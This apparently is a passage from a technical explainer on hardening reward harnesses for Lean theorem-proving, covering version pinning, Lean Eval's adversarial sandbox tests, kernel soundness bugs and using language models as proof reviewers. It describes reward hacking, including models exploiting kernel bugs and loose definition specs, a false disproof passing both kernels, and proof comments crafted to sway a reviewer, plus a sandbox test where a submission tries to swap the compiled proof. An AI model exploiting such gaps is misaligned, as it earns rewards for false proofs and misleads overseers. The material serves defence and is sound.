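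This protection takes little extra time. Xin and colleagues compiled 5,000 proofs in three ways, eight at a time. Starting Lean afresh for each proof took a median of 5.14 seconds. Kimina Lean Server, which reuses running sessions, took 0.75 seconds, and AXLE, which keeps the library loaded but isolates each request, took 1.05 seconds. AXLE processed 2.09 proofs a second, only 2% fewer than Kimina Lean Server's 2.13. All three methods produced the same result on every proof.

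The operator also has to fix the version of every tool, because a change to Lean or the checker changes what earns a reward. Lean Eval, a benchmark of formal mathematics that the Lean project runs, identifies each outside tool by an exact revision. A label such as "latest" would let whoever publishes the tool change it without notice. The May 2026 version of Lean Eval's security document describes a script that blocks any change to the benchmark's automated workflows if the change refers to a tool by such a label.

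A version mismatch can make a correct proof fail. According to Lean's June 2026 instructions, comparator stops with an "incompatible header" error if the tools and the problem were built with different versions of Lean, and this error never indicates a fault in the proof. A harness that gave 0 for every outcome other than acceptance would penalize the policy for an installation error. The harness should discard such attempts instead.

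Keeping the Lean version fixed also preserves its bugs, as Lean 4.9.0 shows. The operator therefore has to update deliberately and check that the problems still mean the same thing. Lean Eval now supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of the mathematical library. According to Lean's current instructions, automated tests confirm that every problem statement compiles on both, but don't compare what the statements mean after elaboration. Each result therefore records the Lean version and the exact revision of the benchmark.

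### Lean Eval's sandbox tests

Lean Eval is not a training harness, but it faces the same kind of adversary, someone who controls the submitted proof and nothing else. The security document describes several tests that attack the sandbox on purpose:

- A dummy submission tries to write to five places, including the home folder and a link that leads out of the project. Only the write to a permitted build folder may succeed.
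- The tester places fake passwords and access keys in the surrounding process. The submission may see only a short list of harmless settings.
- A submission tries to start a background program that outlives the build and replaces the compiled proof before the export program reads it. The sandbox blocks this because it lets the submission start no program except Lean.

The first two tests run on every change to the benchmark and again when someone submits a proof. The maintainers repeat the third by hand after updating Lean, comparator or the sandbox program.

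Testing the sandbox's behaviour is safer than reading its settings, because the sandbox program in use in May 2026 silently ran without protection if the operating system didn't support it. The test needs the permitted write because, if all five writes failed, the tester couldn't tell a working sandbox from a submission that had never run.

The document also listed two weaknesses. At the time, only Lean's official kernel checked the proofs, because nanoda had a problem with text strings. The current instructions require both kernels to accept a proof, and they use a different sandbox program. The second kernel makes it harder for a false proof to pass, but the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 passed both. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

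The other weakness concerns problems that ask for a definition as well as a proof. Comparator requires the submitted definition to have the right type, but leaves its content to the solver. Suppose a problem asks for a sorting function and a proof that its output is always in order. A function that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items. Tan's models exploited the same kind of gap. According to the document, human review of the problem is the only real protection.

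### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a proof and judge whether it makes sense, which none of the five conditions requires. In May 2025 GasStationManager gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both since superseded, the miniF2F proof in which `apply?` hid a missing step. Neither model had access to Lean, but both noticed that `apply?` left the step unproved and commented that the rest of the proof went nowhere.

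They were less reliable on details. Zhu pointed out that o3 also reported several nonexistent errors and that Opus 4 missed a real one. The proof's intermediate step states the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means with the exponent 1/m, which Lean evaluates as natural-number division.

GasStationManager later asked the models to check each intermediate statement by trying sample values and writing an informal proof. Both said the outline was correct, and GasStationManager described the inequality as true. But when m is 2, Lean evaluates 1/m as 0, and any number to the power 0 is 1. The step therefore means that the average of any two non-negative numbers is at least 1, which is false when both are 0. The models had approved the familiar theorem that this step resembles.

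Both models also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 positive whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors (the squares of the primes from 2 to 31). They understood the mathematics but couldn't follow a long chain of tactics. One of the reasons Opus 4 gave was an irrelevant remark in a comment, though Lean ignores comments. If a bad comment can turn a reviewer against a valid proof, a policy might learn to write comments that make an invalid one look convincing.

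The two proofs were hard cases. On a somewhat random selection of other published proofs, GasStationManager found that both models generally understood what was going on. This evidence is too informal to give an error rate.

Requena and colleagues use a reviewer more cautiously. It receives a proof only after the automatic checks have passed, and it mainly confirms that the theorem's statement hasn't changed. Comparator can check this more reliably because it also detects a local instance that changes the meaning of `+`. Requena and colleagues name SafeVerify and leanchecker as possible improvements.

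A reviewer should therefore flag proofs for a person or a stricter checker to examine, rather than be a sixth factor in the reward. As a factor, it would withhold rewards from valid proofs that are hard to read and give the policy an incentive to write for the reviewer. A reviewer can also help explain a proof that another check has flagged. When GasStationManager asked o3 about one of Kimina's uses of `native_decide`, o3 explained that the proof was counting the elements of a small set, which a person could then confirm.
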